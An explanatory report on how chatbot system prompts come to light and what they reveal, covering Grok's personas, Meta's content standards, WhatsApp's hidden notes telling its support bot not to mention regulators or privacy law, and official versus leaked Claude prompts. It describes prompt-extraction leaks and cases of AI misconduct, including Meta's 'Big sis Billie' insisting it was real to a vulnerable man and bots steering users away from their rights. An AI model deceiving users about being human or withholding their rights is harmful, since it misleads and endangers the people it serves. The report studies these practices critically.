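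Such a prompt steers the chatbot, but it is less clear whether it also manipulates users. Someone who picks a mode called "conspiracies" has asked for conspiracy theories, and the label gives them roughly the same information as the prompt would. In February 2025, by contrast, a user who asked Grok about misinformation had no reason to expect that it was ignoring sources critical of Musk and Trump.

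However, the label does not cover everything in the prompt. A user who wants to hear a character rant has not necessarily agreed to let it try to persuade him or keep him talking. The label also does not help people who cannot judge what it means. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) found that Grok's website did not ask users their age, so a thirteen-year-old could open Conspiracy Mode and the adult companions. In the mobile app, a thirteen-year-old could do the same by entering a false date of birth.

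The testers also saw Grok endorse claims that the moon landing was fake and that vaccines are harmful. When a tester described hearing voices, it responded with a story about government surveillance through "smart drywall". But these tests covered several modes, so the replies can't be attributed only to the conspiracist's prompt. 404 Media later reported on a study, *"AI Psychosis" in Context*, in which researchers held conversations of more than 100 turns built around the belief that reality is a computer simulation. The study found Grok, GPT-4o and Gemini riskier than the newer GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Neither GPT-4o nor Gemini is a conspiracy persona, so a chatbot can encourage a delusion without being told to play a conspiracist.

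The therapist persona is harder to defend than the conspiracist. *Grok cant decide if its therapist companion is a therapist or not* (iwirednews, 2025) reports that a visible disclaimer told users Grok was "not a therapist" and advised them to seek professional help, while the hidden prompt told it to respond like a real authority on mental health. The page is an anonymous repost of a news article, so it is weak evidence for the details, though 404 Media also lists a therapist among the exposed personas. If the report is accurate, the disclaimer and the prompt contradicted each other. A user in distress might reasonably go by the character's manner, which xAI had designed, and forget the disclaimer.

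Press coverage often treated the leak as evidence of harm. OECD's *Leaked Grok AI Prompts Reveal Risky and Harmful Personas* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents, classed the affair as one in which harm had already occurred, but several of the entry's AI-written summaries found only a risk of future harm. The second reading fits the evidence better, because the prompts show what xAI had designed or was considering. Showing that a persona had hurt anyone would require records of actual conversations.

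### Instructions to keep users talking

The line about follow-up questions in the conspiracist persona's prompt is an engagement instruction, meant to prolong a conversation. On its own, it is weak evidence of xAI's motives, because language tutoring and medical intake also require follow-up questions, and the prompt asked for them only "when appropriate".

xAI's statement on Grok's antisemitic posts of July 2025, which Willison (2025) reproduced, is better evidence that such wording can matter, since it put part of the blame on the words "keep it engaging". But that bot answered strangers in public arguments, and the same words might do no harm in a private chat about cooking.

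Ani's instructions and the app's design both encourage engagement. MediaPost's *xAI's Chatbot 'Companions' Raise Safety, Moderation Concerns* quotes xAI's description of the character as "codependent" and as expected to initiate sexual content, and reports that she becomes more explicit after a certain level of engagement. Much of what rewards this engagement is in the app, so a reader who had only Ani's prompt could see her clinging personality but would miss most of the incentives to return. Common Sense Media found that users could unlock clothing for a companion by keeping up a "streak", that time spent talking raised the level of the relationship, and that the app sent notifications inviting users back.

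### Meta's content standards

On 14 August 2025, four days before the Grok personas became news, Reuters published two stories by Jeff Horwitz about Meta's chatbots. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* lists both among the work that won the 2026 prize for beat reporting. Horwitz had obtained "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", an internal document of more than 200 pages that covered the Meta AI assistant and the chatbots on Facebook, WhatsApp and Instagram.

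Meta wrote the standards for staff and contractors, defining what they should treat as acceptable behaviour when building and training the company's AI products. The standards could therefore shape a model before it received a system prompt.

Meta's standards also paired acceptable examples with unacceptable ones, which showed what the company allowed. A system prompt might tell a model to avoid graphic violence without defining it, whereas Meta's standards allowed a picture of a boy punching a girl in the face but not a realistic picture of one small girl impaling another. In the same standards, Meta advised staff that Meta AI could deflect a request for a topless picture of Taylor Swift by showing her with an enormous fish.

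Some examples came with reasons, which prompts often omit. The standards allowed an answer recommending healing crystals for advanced colon cancer because "there is no policy requirement for information to be accurate", though Meta's chats opened with a warning that information might be inaccurate. The standards show that Meta had considered such answers and decided to tolerate them. A reader who saw only the answer might have taken it for a mistake that Meta wanted to fix.

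The passages on children caused the most outrage. The standards permitted romantic role play with minors, but prohibited describing a child under thirteen as sexually desirable. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, called the examples "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies". Such a specific limit suggests that someone had thought about how far a chatbot could go, which is hard to reconcile with an isolated mistake. The document also listed approvals from Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist. System prompts don't list approvals, so after Grok's February instruction came to light, outsiders had to rely on an xAI executive's account of who had written it.

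The standards did not necessarily describe replies that Meta considered "ideal or even preferable", and they do not show how often a chatbot produced the permitted replies. Willison (2025) nonetheless considered such documents some of the best available documentation of how AI systems can be expected to behave, and found it frustrating that companies keep them confidential.

Meta confirmed the document was genuine. It told Reuters it had removed the passages allowing chatbots to flirt or engage in romantic role play with children, and was revising the rest. Stone said such conversations should never have been allowed and admitted that enforcement had been inconsistent. Horwitz reported that the company had not revised other passages Reuters had flagged and declined to provide the updated text. Meta had not changed the provisions that let chatbots give false information or engage in romantic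 role play with adults.

Meta said it made the deletions after Reuters sent questions in early August. In *Letter to Meta on AI chatbots*, US Senator Markey wrote that the revision came later, after Reuters had made the rules public. In both accounts, outside scrutiny prompted the change. But Meta kept the new text private, so outsiders could not check the deletions as Willison had checked OpenAI's edit.

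Horwitz's second story was about "Big sis Billie", a chatbot that Meta had created itself. Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old man in New Jersey whose mind had declined after a stroke, exchanged romantic messages with it on Facebook Messenger. He repeatedly asked whether Billie was real. The chatbot assured him that it was and gave him an address in New York. In March 2025 he fell while hurrying to catch a train to the city, and he died three days later. Meta declined to comment on his death.

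The standards placed no restriction on chatbots claiming to be real people or proposing to meet users. This gap is more significant in a document of more than 200 pages than it would be in a short prompt. Current and former employees told Horwitz that the policies reflected an emphasis on boosting engagement. Two of them said that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had scolded managers for being too cautious and had complained that safety restrictions made the chatbots boring. Meta had no comment on this. Four months after Wongbandue's death, a Reuters reporter found that Billie was still suggesting dates.

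The messages show what Billie did, and the standards show that Meta had no written rule against it. Billie's system prompt could reveal whether Meta instructed the character to flirt and pose as human or merely failed to stop it.

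## WhatsApp's support bot in 2026: instructions not to mention regulators

WhatsApp, Meta's messaging app, has an AI chatbot that answers support requests. In October 2026, Dan Saltman published chatbot instructions that he had found in the code of WhatsApp's public help pages (*WhatsApp's Hidden Notes Told AI Not to Recommend a Regulator*, 2026). One instruction was not to recommend a privacy regulator to people who could not delete their accounts, and another was not to cite privacy law to people who mentioned legal action.

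Saltman runs Redact, a company whose software deletes people's old posts and messages in bulk. He noticed the first hidden text on 8 October, then read all 545 pages the help centre linked to and saved a copy of each. He counted 102 hidden blocks on 80 pages, or about one page in seven. Redact has a commercial interest, since people who struggle to delete an account are potential customers, but Saltman wrote that most of the blocks were harmless.

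Many of the instructions clarified terms that users confuse or directed questions to the right page. Fonseca (2026), in *Chatbot do WhatsApp tinha ordens secretas*, describes an instruction to treat a user's remark about being deaf as context about the person, not as a request for support. Another was never to suggest entering a false age, according to The Hacker News' *WhatsApp Hid Instructions in Help Pages* (2026). A few were more restrictive. For a user who had lost their number, the page on deactivated accounts gave waiting as "the ONLY correct answer". On the page about reporting and blocking, the bot was instructed to say that WhatsApp handles reports internally and to share no further steps or timeframes.

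### How the notes reached the bot

A web page can contain text that a browser receives but does not display. Rijo (2026), in *WhatsApp help pages hid 102 AI orders, one barring regulator referrals*, reports that the notes sat near a page element named "HelpContentGalaxyLLMInclude" (LLM means large language model). The name suggests that WhatsApp's software includes the notes when it passes a help page to the chatbot. WhatsApp has confirmed that the notes were for its support bot, but did not explain in its reported replies how the bot receives them.

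For each question, the software most likely retrieves a relevant help page and adds both the page and its notes to the conversation, which would make the notes injected instructions. WhatsApp apparently attached instructions to the facts on its help pages, unlike the kettle shop, whose returns page contained only facts.

If so, WhatsApp could have published the bot's entire system prompt without revealing any of the 102 blocks. A user who got the bot to repeat everything it had received would have seen only the blocks from pages retrieved in that conversation, and would have had to ask about dozens of topics to collect the rest. A public history of edits to the system prompt, like the one xAI kept on GitHub, would not show changes to help pages either.

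The instruction about legal action was on the page about reporting and blocking, so the bot may also have received it only when the software retrieved that page. If someone mentioned a lawyer while asking about a lost phone, the bot might not have received the instruction. But its wording covers any mention of a lawyer, and it would have applied more widely if the software combined notes from several pages.

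The help centres of Facebook and Instagram share WhatsApp's system, but Redact found no such notes on the 300 pages it examined there. Meta may not use them there, or it may use them without the fault that exposed the WhatsApp notes.

### Users who could not delete their accounts

Users can delete a WhatsApp account only in the app, on their main phone, with a working number. A visible note on the help page tells users who have lost the phone or the number that WhatsApp deletes a deactivated account after 30 days and "generally" deletes an inactive one after 120 days, or 365 days in the US.

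The bot's hidden instructions were to give the same waiting periods, though they omitted the word "generally". They also prohibited it from recommending contact with "any Data Protection Authority, regulator, or supervisory authority", suggesting that WhatsApp could delete the account manually, or recommending the use of a different phone with an active number.

WhatsApp (2026) is more forthcoming in its privacy policy for Europe. It tells users that they have the right to complain to the Irish Data Protection Commission, its lead regulator in the EU, or to any other competent data protection authority, and the right to have their information erased. Both rights come from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law.

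The policy and the note conflict directly over the regulator, because WhatsApp told the bot to leave out an option that the policy describes to users. They conflict less clearly over deletion, because a right to erasure doesn't necessarily mean that support staff can delete an account by hand, particularly if they can't tell whether the person asking owns it. If staff can't delete accounts, the second prohibition stopped the bot from making a false promise. The third is harder to explain, because someone who has lost a phone but kept the number might reasonably try signing in on another phone, and the note gives no reason for the bot not to suggest it.

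A European who followed the bot's advice could wait about seven months. WhatsApp normally deletes the account after 120 days, then allows itself up to 90 more days to delete or de-identify the data, and backup copies may last somewhat longer. Saltman objects that a locked-out user got only one answer, "to wait up to a year", but a year is the American figure, and the European policy does not cover Americans.

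The note didn't take away anyone's rights, and anyone could still read about them in the privacy policy. But people who ask a support bot what to do may not read a long policy as well, especially if the bot has told them to just wait.

### Users who mentioned a lawyer

The second note applied when a user mentioned "legal action, lawsuits, lawyers, attorneys, courts, or litigation". It told the bot to avoid legal opinions, legal debate and statements about whether WhatsApp was liable, and to refer legal matters to a qualified professional. It also barred the bot from citing or referring to WhatsApp's terms of service and privacy policy. Another line barred it from referring to privacy laws, "including when a user raises them directly". Its examples were the GDPR, Brazil's LGPD and California's CCPA.

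Suppose a user in Dublin tells the bot that her lawyer thinks the GDPR entitles her to have her data erased, and asks whether that is correct. WhatsApp's policy mentions both the GDPR and her right to erasure. A bot that followed the note could only advise her to consult a lawyer. It could not confirm that the right exists or point her to the policy.

### WhatsApp's explanation

WhatsApp told the magazine WIRED that the notes had appeared in the pages because of a bug, which it had fixed. Its spokesman, Joshua Breckman, said the company wanted its support chatbots to focus on giving "the best advice to users about WhatsApp" and "not to offer legal advice". Fonseca reports that Breckman also said WhatsApp provides transparent information about users' rights.

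This is a good reason for much of the second note, though not for some of the other lines. A bot that misread the law could talk a user out of a valid claim, and a claimant could quote the bot's remarks about liability to support a claim against the company.

| Instruction, shortened | Does "no legal advice" explain it? |
|---|---|
| Give no legal opinions or defences on WhatsApp's behalf | Yes |
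| Do not say whether WhatsApp is liable | Yes |
| Do not interpret privacy law | Yes |
| Do not mention privacy law, even if the user does | Only in part |
| Do not cite or refer to the privacy policy | Only in part |
| Do not recommend a regulator | No |
| Do not suggest that WhatsApp can delete the account manually | No, but it may be accurate advice about the product |
| Do not recommend using a different phone | No, and the purpose is unclear |

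Cornelißen (2026), in *WhatsApp-Bot sollte Aufsicht verschweigen*, accepts that a support bot should not assess lawsuits, but argues that telling someone a responsible regulator exists is not legal advice. That seems right. The instruction not to mention regulators was in a note about lost phones and cancelled numbers, so it applied even if the user had asked nothing about the law. WhatsApp's privacy policy also already contained a suitable sentence, which the bot could have repeated or linked to without interpreting anything.

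Breckman's point about transparent information helps WhatsApp only with the first note, since the policy is public and the bot was free to mention it. Under the second note, the bot could not refer to the document containing this information once a user brought up a lawyer.

WhatsApp could have made a better argument for the line about regulators, though it is not reported to have done so. People around the world use the help page, so a bot that recommended regulators might send some of them to one with no power to help. It might also prompt complaints about accounts that WhatsApp was going to delete anyway. But an exception for Europe would have solved the first problem, and the same note already included a country-specific rule, a longer waiting period for American users.

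### Why the text is well authenticated

Saltman read the text in the pages' code rather than asking a chatbot for it, so a chatbot cannot have invented it. The Internet Archive, a nonprofit that stores old versions of web pages, also has a copy of the deletion page from 9 October with the hidden text and one from 18 October without it. WIRED's journalists found the instructions themselves in the code of archived copies from 9 October, according to InternetUA's *Скандальний злив коду* (2026), a Ukrainian report on WIRED's article. WhatsApp then confirmed that the instructions were for its chatbot.

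Few leaks are as well documented as WhatsApp's notes. The evidence includes a dated copy held by an organisation with no stake in the dispute. When users found Grok's instruction about Musk and Trump, by comparison, the public had screenshots of the chatbot's output and a statement from an xAI executive. The evidence for WhatsApp's notes is strongest for the two that caused concern. The total of 102 comes from Saltman's own count, though WhatsApp is not reported to have disputed it.

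Saltman found both notes still in place at 21:40 UTC on 15 October, and all 102 blocks gone when he checked again at 02:08 UTC on 18 October. WhatsApp removed them after WIRED contacted it.

### What remains unknown

WhatsApp did not say how long the notes had been visible or whether other companies' chatbots could read them. According to Cornelißen, Redact found that WhatsApp's server also sent the notes to the programs that collect pages for Google and Bing. An AI search tool that used the page could therefore have received instructions meant for WhatsApp's own bot.

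It is also unclear whether the support bot still receives the notes. WhatsApp called their exposure a bug but defended their purpose, so it may have fixed the pages and kept using the instructions. Meta said in 2025 that it had deleted passages from its content standards, but there are no reports of WhatsApp saying anything similar about the line on regulators.

Nobody has shown that the bot followed the instructions. Redact read them but did not examine the chatbot's answers, according to The Hacker News. There is some reason to doubt that the bot complied, because retrieved text often has less authority than a system prompt. WhatsApp would have needed a way to make the bot follow these notes, perhaps a line in the system prompt or software that separated them from the rest of the page. Outsiders could ask the bot today what a locked-out user should do, but they could not remove the note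 and ask again.

WhatsApp's own records of support chats could show what the bot told people, but they may not last. WhatsApp's European policy is generally to keep support communications for 30 days after dealing with them or 90 days after receiving them, whichever is sooner. Under that rule, most conversations from before the notes came down will be gone by the middle of January 2027. The company may keep records longer for a legal or regulatory matter, and it generally keeps correspondence about GDPR requests for a year, but a chat with the bot would be kept that long only if WhatsApp counts it as such a request.

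The same uncertainty applies to whether WhatsApp broke the law. Cornelißen argues that a bot must not filter out information that the GDPR requires a company to give users, such as how to complain. WhatsApp can answer that its privacy policy already provides this. But under Article 12 of the GDPR, a company that does not act on a person's request to use one of their rights must also tell that person that they can complain to a regulator, which the note told the bot not to recommend. The case would therefore depend on whether asking a support bot to delete an account counts as a formal request for erasure, and whether answering "wait 120 days" amounts to not acting on it. If WhatsApp separately sent such users the required notice, the bot's omission might not matter legally.

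Ireland's Data Protection Commission is not known to have commented on the notes by early December 2026. On 4 December its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026) announced that several technology companies had dropped plans to train AI models on people's private communications. It did not name the companies or mention support chatbots. The statement covered only the use of personal data for training, so the omission does not indicate what the commission thinks of WhatsApp's instructions.

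## Claude's published and leaked prompts compared

Anthropic publishes part of the prompt behind its Claude apps, and volunteers have leaked much longer versions. Comparing them shows what Anthropic leaves out when it discloses instructions voluntarily. Outsiders could not make the same comparison for Meta, which published neither its content standards nor the instructions for WhatsApp's support bot.

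### What Anthropic publishes

According to ITPro's *Anthropic wants to demystify the inner workings of its Claude AI models*, Alex Albert, Anthropic's head of developer relations, announced on 26 August 2024 that the company would add system prompts to its release notes. The first batch covered Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Willison (2024) reported in *Anthropic Release Notes* that the company also promised to record future changes. Alastair Paterson, who runs Harmonic Security, told ITPro that Anthropic seemed to want to look more open than OpenAI and Google. If so, Anthropic also has a reason to choose carefully what it publishes.

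The release notes cover the Claude website and apps but not the API, which outside developers use to build their own products. In *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, Willison (2026) regretted that the notes also leave out Claude Code and Claude Cowork, Anthropic's tools for delegating programming and office work. Even for the apps, Anthropic publishes only one of the versions in use.

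The largest omission from the published prompts is the text about tools. A tool is a function the model can call, such as a web search or a program that creates files. The prompt has to tell the model what each tool does, what information the tool needs and when to use it. Willison (2026) describes asking Claude to list its tools in April 2026, in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*. Claude listed 23, including ones for maps, recipes and sports results. Anthropic had published none of their descriptions.

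### The published safety instructions

Anthropic's French help page *Invites système de Claude Opus 5* (2026) contains the English text of the official Claude Opus 5 prompt of 24 July 2026. Under this prompt, Claude should help by default and decline only if helping would create a specific risk of serious harm. It should not decline a request merely because it is edgy or uncomfortable. Stricter rules cover weapons, malicious code and child safety. For weapons, Claude should judge the conversation as a whole, since someone could otherwise assemble a dangerous answer in small steps.

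When someone is in distress, Claude should put their wellbeing before their request. It can suggest professional help but should not diagnose them, and it can acknowledge their feelings without endorsing a delusion. It should also let people end the conversation when they want to, which is the opposite of an instruction to keep users engaged.

On politics, the prompt treats a request to argue for a position as a request for the best case its defenders would make. Claude presents that case as theirs and ends with opposing views. It can decline to share its own opinion or to answer a contested question in one word. The 9 November version in Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) has much longer rules on politicians and voting. Claude should treat every side with the same willingness, effort and tone. It can name a candidate who fits a voter's stated views, but should not name a party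 or fill in a ballot.

These instructions are political, as Grok's were in February 2025, and readers may disagree with them, but anyone can look them up without extracting the prompt from the chatbot.

The official prompt also states that Anthropic may add reminders to a conversation, for instance when a classifier flags something. It lists six kinds of reminder but doesn't give their full wording.

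### The leaks of 2025 and 2026

In early May 2025 Ásgeir Thor Johnson, who maintains one of the community archives, got Claude to reproduce a far longer prompt. *Claude's System Prompt* (2025) reports that it was 16,739 words long, more than seven times the length of the ChatGPT prompt for OpenAI's o4-mini. Nearly 80% of the text was about tools, with more than 1,700 words describing the Google Drive search tool alone.

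Anthropic's release notes support part of this leak. Two of the leaked instructions, on counting letters and on spotting altered versions of classic puzzles, also appear in the Claude 3.7 prompt quoted in *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt* (Willison, 2025). There was no official text to compare with the leaked sections on tools.

Warwick Business School's *Caution* described the prompt leaked in May 2025 as about 24,000 tokens long and argued that it exposed "built-in bias" that could mislead investors. For example, the prompt told Claude not to correct a user's terminology, so an analyst's mistaken label might go unchallenged. This is plausible, but the article reported no test of Claude's answers. It also presented two passages as exposed by the leak, although Anthropic published both that month in its Claude 4 prompt. One told Claude not to explain its refusals, and the other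 stated who had won the 2024 US election.

The Claude 4 prompt leaked within days too. Pliny, who had captured ChatGPT's prompts in April, posted a text of more than 60,000 characters, according to The Decoder's *Claude 4 can apparently follow a 60,000-character system prompt*. Johnson's earlier capture was 110 kilobytes, or roughly 110,000 characters. The two captures may simply have included different tools, though Anthropic might also have shortened the prompt between models.

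In July 2026, a text of about 200,000 characters circulated as the leaked prompt of Claude Opus 5. The official prompt is roughly a tenth as long, at about 3,200 words, so outsiders can check only a small part of the leak against it. But the official text shows which passages were never secret. In one, Anthropic instructs Claude on what to say to users who chose Fable 5, a more capable model, but got an answer from Opus 5. Anthropic explains there that its safeguards redirect queries on some topics and sometimes catch harmless ones. Someone who saw this passage only in a leak might mistake the practice for a secret one.

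The biggest leak so far came in November 2026, a little over two hours after Claude Fable 5.2 launched. Pliny posted 953,659 characters, while the official prompt has 31,881, according to *Claude新旗舰刚发，95万字绝密提示词被扒光了* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网. The report says Pliny took the text from Claude Code, whereas the official prompt is for the chat apps, yet it concludes that Anthropic had published less than 3.4% of the text. The leak included 128 tools and 44 packaged skills, which are instructions for particular jobs such as booking a restaurant by phone.

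### How the study of 407 prompts worked

Patsakis and colleagues compared official and leaked prompts for the same models. They collected their 407 files between 17 June and 11 July 2026, including 231 from Johnson's archive. They left out Claude Code's separate tool and skill documentation because it describes the agent's tools and is not its system prompt. By that rule, much of the Fable 5.2 leak might not count as a system prompt either.

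To find duplicate prompts, the researchers listed every run of five consecutive words in each file. For each pair of files from one company, they divided the number of runs the files shared by the number of distinct runs in the two combined. They treated pairs scoring 0.85 or more as near-duplicates, unless the file names referred to different models. This exception was necessary because prompts that Anthropic released on the same day for two models could score 0.97.

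The researchers had 370 distinct documents after counting each group of near-duplicates once. They kept the copies because agreement between archives is some evidence that a capture is accurate, but 341 of the files had no second copy.

One person sorted the files by hand into six types of product. Of these, 155 were for chat assistants, 108 for coding agents, 99 for small or embedded assistants, and the rest for autonomous agents, app builders and search tools. A program then split every prompt into paragraphs and assigned each one to the category, such as tools, safety policy, formatting or memory, whose keywords it matched best. A paragraph that told Claude both how to search and what not to quote would count under only one category.

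The researchers tested this program on 48 passages, six from each category, and it was right on 35. For tools and safety, it was right on four of the six in each. They also scored the test by keywords, without independent human coders, so the test's answers may contain errors. The percentages below are reliable enough to show large differences but not small ones.

### Five matched pairs

All the official prompts in the collection were Anthropic's, and for five of its models the researchers also had a leaked one.

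| Model | Official words | Leaked words | Containment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 2,677 | 17,501 | 88% |
| Opus 4.6 | 2,819 | 14,190 | 86% |
| Opus 4.7 | 3,678 | 21,177 | 76% |
| Opus 4.8 | 3,344 | 24,784 | 94% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 2,882 | 23,425 | 38% |
| Mean | 3,080 | 20,215 | 76% |

Containment here is the share of the official prompt's five-word runs that appear verbatim in the leaked file. For example, the phrase "Claude never curses unless the person asks", from the official Opus 5 prompt, contains three such runs, starting at "Claude", "never" and "curses". If a leaked copy had "user" in place of "person", only the run starting at "Claude" would match, so the phrase's containment would be 33% even though six of its seven words were the same.

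The official prompt for Fable 5 has 2,677 words, so it contains at most 2,673 five-word runs. At 88% containment, about 2,350 of these appear in the leaked file and about 320 do not. The leaked file might lack one passage of roughly 320 words, or it might differ in as few as 64 scattered words, since changing one word can break five runs. The researchers' measure for duplicates would give this pair only about 13%, because the leaked file is so much longer and that lowers the score.

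Four of the five leaked files include most of the official text. These four average 86%, and Sonnet 4.6, at 38%, lowers the overall mean to 76%. The overlap supports the shared part of each leak but not the thousands of words around it, since a forger could have started by pasting in the official prompt. The low figure for Sonnet 4.6 doesn't prove that leak false, because the leaker may have captured one of the versions that Anthropic does not publish.

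### What fills the prompts

The program classified 58% of the words under tools, 12.4% under formatting and style, 7.4% under memory and context, and 5% under safety policy. For coding agents and autonomous agents, the share for tools exceeded 80%. Patsakis and colleagues conclude that a leaked prompt is closer to a configuration file than to a statement of values.

Other measures support this finding. Of the 4,725 lines the researchers found with emphatic words such as "NEVER" or "CRITICAL", 639 were about using tools and only 56 about harmful content. A standard readability program also found that the share of difficult words fell from roughly 30% in short prompts to 15% in the longest ones, which suggests that companies lengthen prompts mainly with plain, repetitive text. The readability result does not depend on the program that sorted the paragraphs.

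The share of words is a poor guide to importance, though. The researchers acknowledge that a single sentence can be decisive, and the February 2025 instruction to ignore sources critical of Musk and Trump would barely have changed these percentages.

Anthropic's prompts mention harmful subjects 69 times per 10,000 words, compared with 66 for xAI's and 37 for OpenAI's. The total counts, 6,192 for Anthropic and 1,042 for OpenAI, exaggerate the difference between those two companies because Anthropic's prompts are much longer.

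Some companies' prompts share text. More than half of the five-word runs in the prompt for RooCode, a coding assistant, also appear in the prompt for Cline. RooCode's developers built it from Cline's public code, so overlap is expected. The figure is 40% between the prompts for Anthropic's and Perplexity's browser assistants, and the researchers could not tell from the text whether one company had followed the other or both had followed a common convention. Prompts can also be similar in meaning with little shared wording. The prompts for the coding agents Devin and Amp scored 0.915 out of 1 on similarity of meaning, but only 0.014 on shared runs.

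Many prompts contain opposing instructions. The researchers found instructions to be both brief and thorough in 286 files, which may be reasonable if each applies to different questions.

### Why leaked histories exaggerate change

Archives keep old prompts, so readers can compare versions to look for changes in a company's policy. Patsakis and colleagues compared successive versions of official and leaked Claude prompts, counting the words added and removed from one version to the next. The average change was 1,319 words for the official Sonnet prompts and 1,424 for the official Opus prompts. In a series made up only of leaked Claude prompts, it was 15,049.

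The largest change between leaked prompts was from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7. It added 16,946 words, 10,262 of them about tools, and removed 9,959. Yet Willison believed that the list of tools had not changed between those two models. Anthropic may have rewritten the tool descriptions, but it is at least as likely that one capture included sections the other had missed. The researchers treat the leaked series as evidence that the record of leaks is unstable, not that the product changed.

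The changes between the published prompts for the same two models are easier to interpret. Willison found that Anthropic had greatly expanded the section on child safety, added rules on disordered eating, and allowed Claude to decline to give one-word answers on contested issues. A journalist with only the two leaked prompts would have had to find these changes among nearly 27,000 words of additions and deletions.

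### Selective publication or missing manuals

The official and leaked prompts may differ because Anthropic publishes only the parts that make it look responsible, or because it publishes its general instructions and leaves out the manuals for its tools.

Safety policy takes up 34.5% of the words on average in the five official prompts, against 8.9% in the leaked ones, so the official text gives the impression that safety dominates Claude's instructions. This suggests selective publication, but less strongly when the percentages are converted into word counts. The following counts are rough, since they multiply average shares by average lengths.

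| Type of text | Official words | Leaked words | Extra in the leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools and procedures | 530 | 11,560 | 11,030 |
| Safety policy | 1,060 | 1,800 | 740 |
| Everything else | 1,490 | 6,850 | 5,360 |

The leaked prompts contain more safety text than the official ones. It makes up a smaller share of them only because the other text increases by a larger proportion. Tool manuals missing from the official prompts account for most of the gap, but not all of it. Patsakis and colleagues describe the extra material as roughly 17,000 words about tools and protocols, but their own percentages put only about 11,000 words in that category.

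Some of the tool instructions in Claude's prompt do more than explain a tool. In May 2025 Willison found 6,471 tokens of search instructions in the leaked Claude 4 prompt that were missing from the official one. They included strict copyright rules, one of which told Claude never to apologise for or admit to infringement "even if accused by the user". The stated reason was that Claude is not a lawyer, which is similar to WhatsApp's reason for keeping its bot away from legal advice. But the rule also protected Anthropic, and people who read only the release notes would not have known about it.

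By September 2026 Anthropic had added even stricter rules against reproducing lyrics, books and pictures to its published prompt for Fable 5.1. The company was evidently willing to show that it restricts Claude for legal reasons. Willison doubted that the timing was a coincidence, because news had broken within days that two music publishers were suing Anthropic over song lyrics. A published ban on lyrics might help a company facing such a lawsuit, so publishing these rules is weak evidence of a general commitment to openness.

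The official prompt for Fable 5 let Claude end a conversation with an abusive user after one warning. The official prompt for Fable 5.1 omits this rule, but Anthropic appears to have moved it to a separate block. When Willison asked the model, its answer included a detailed procedure for ending conversations and placed the rules in one of several blocks that Anthropic adds after the core prompt, depending on which features are on. A model's account of its own instructions can be wrong, but this one is consistent with the leaked prompts.

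If Anthropic decides block by block what to publish, it may have omitted some blocks without intending to hide anything. The omissions can still keep users from seeing rules that matter to them, just as WhatsApp could have published its bot's system prompt without revealing the note about regulators.

A line in the Fable 5.2 leak raises a similar concern. According to 凤凰网, it says that Anthropic deliberately trained the model to be worse at optimising low-level code for AI chips. The article interprets this as a way to stop others using Claude to train rival models, but doesn't say whether the official Fable 5.2 prompt also contains the line. Safety is another possible motive. The official Opus 5 prompt of 30 October listed AI research among the areas where Fable 5.1 had additional safety measures, but Anthropic omitted that area when it described Fable 5.2 on 9 November. If 凤凰网's account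 is right, a reader who saw only the Opus 5 prompts might have thought Anthropic had lifted a restriction when it had moved at least part of it into training.

The study sorted text by function without recording whom each rule benefits, so it cannot establish how often this happens. A better test would count the rules that protect Anthropic's legal position, reputation or revenue in both the unpublished blocks and the official prompts. The results would apply only to Anthropic.

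## How to tell whether a leaked prompt is real

Anthropic publishes official system prompts for Claude, so outsiders can check part of a leaked Claude prompt against them. Most companies publish nothing comparable, so readers have to judge a leak by how someone obtained it, whether other leaked copies match it, and whether the chatbot behaves as if it had received that text.

### How a leak can be wrong

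A model may invent its instructions. Willison (2025) reported in *Claude 4.5 Opus' Soul Document* that Richard Weiss, who got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long account of its values, was used to Claude models making up sections at the start of their system prompts. Models can also be wrong about simpler facts. In *Just Ask*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) questioned 41 commercial models about their instructions, and 11 named the wrong company as their developer. Six of those never gave the right answer, however often the researchers asked.

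Genuine text can also mislead, because it may be partial or out of date. Lin and colleagues had a 102,000-character prompt for Claude Opus 4.6, while another archive had a 237,000-character one that included full tool descriptions. Two captures of the GPT-5 prompt overlapped by only 26%, which the researchers attributed to different dates and tool settings.

A leak may also be one variant among several, as xAI's template for Grok showed. Companies that resell access to a model can add their own text. *AgentProv* (2026) examined 75 access points on OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to many companies' models. It found that 44% departed from the model's official message format, and some of these inserted hidden system prompts.

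The person who posts a leaked prompt can shorten it, tidy it or add a line. Patsakis and colleagues warn that files in the archives may be reconstructed or modified, and most have no second copy to check them against.

Finally, the model may be repeating an older leak, which is hard to spot because the text was once a real system prompt. Leaked prompts are public, and developers train models on text from the web, so a model might recite last year's instructions as its current ones. A search tool can cause the same confusion, as Willison suspected when users claimed to have extracted Grok 4 Heavy's prompt.

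### Ranking the checks

| Check, strongest first | What it can establish | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| The company confirms the text | The company wrote it and, usually, used it | Bing's Sydney rules; Grok's February 2025 instruction about Musk and Trump; the old instructions added to Grok in July 2025; Meta's content standards; WhatsApp's notes |
| Someone has a first-hand copy from the company's own files, ideally archived | The company wrote it | WhatsApp's notes; Grok's personas |
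| The text matches a published prompt | The shared passages are real | The Grok 3 prompt captured by 4 May 2025; most of the matched Claude pairs |
| Independent extractions agree | The model did not improvise the text | Sydney, before Microsoft confirmed it |
| The text is merely plausible | Very little | The supposed wording of Grok's "white genocide" instruction; most of the Claude Fable 5.2 leak |

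Confirmation from the company is the best evidence, because only the company knows what its software sent to the model. It is more convincing when it embarrasses the company, as most of these confirmations did. But it rarely covers every word of a prompt. When Amanda Askell of Anthropic confirmed Weiss's document, she added that the extractions "aren't always completely accurate", though most were faithful. OpenAI said that the line about matching a user's "vibe" had not caused ChatGPT's flattery in April 2025, which implies that the line was real. The evidence for the rest of that prompt comes from Pliny's captures.

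xAI's statement of May 2025 was narrower still, because the company never released the altered text of Grok's prompt, as Kröger and Barkett (2025) note in *Don't Change My View*. The version that Zeynep Tufekci obtained from Grok therefore stays at the bottom of the scale, even though the change itself is at the top.

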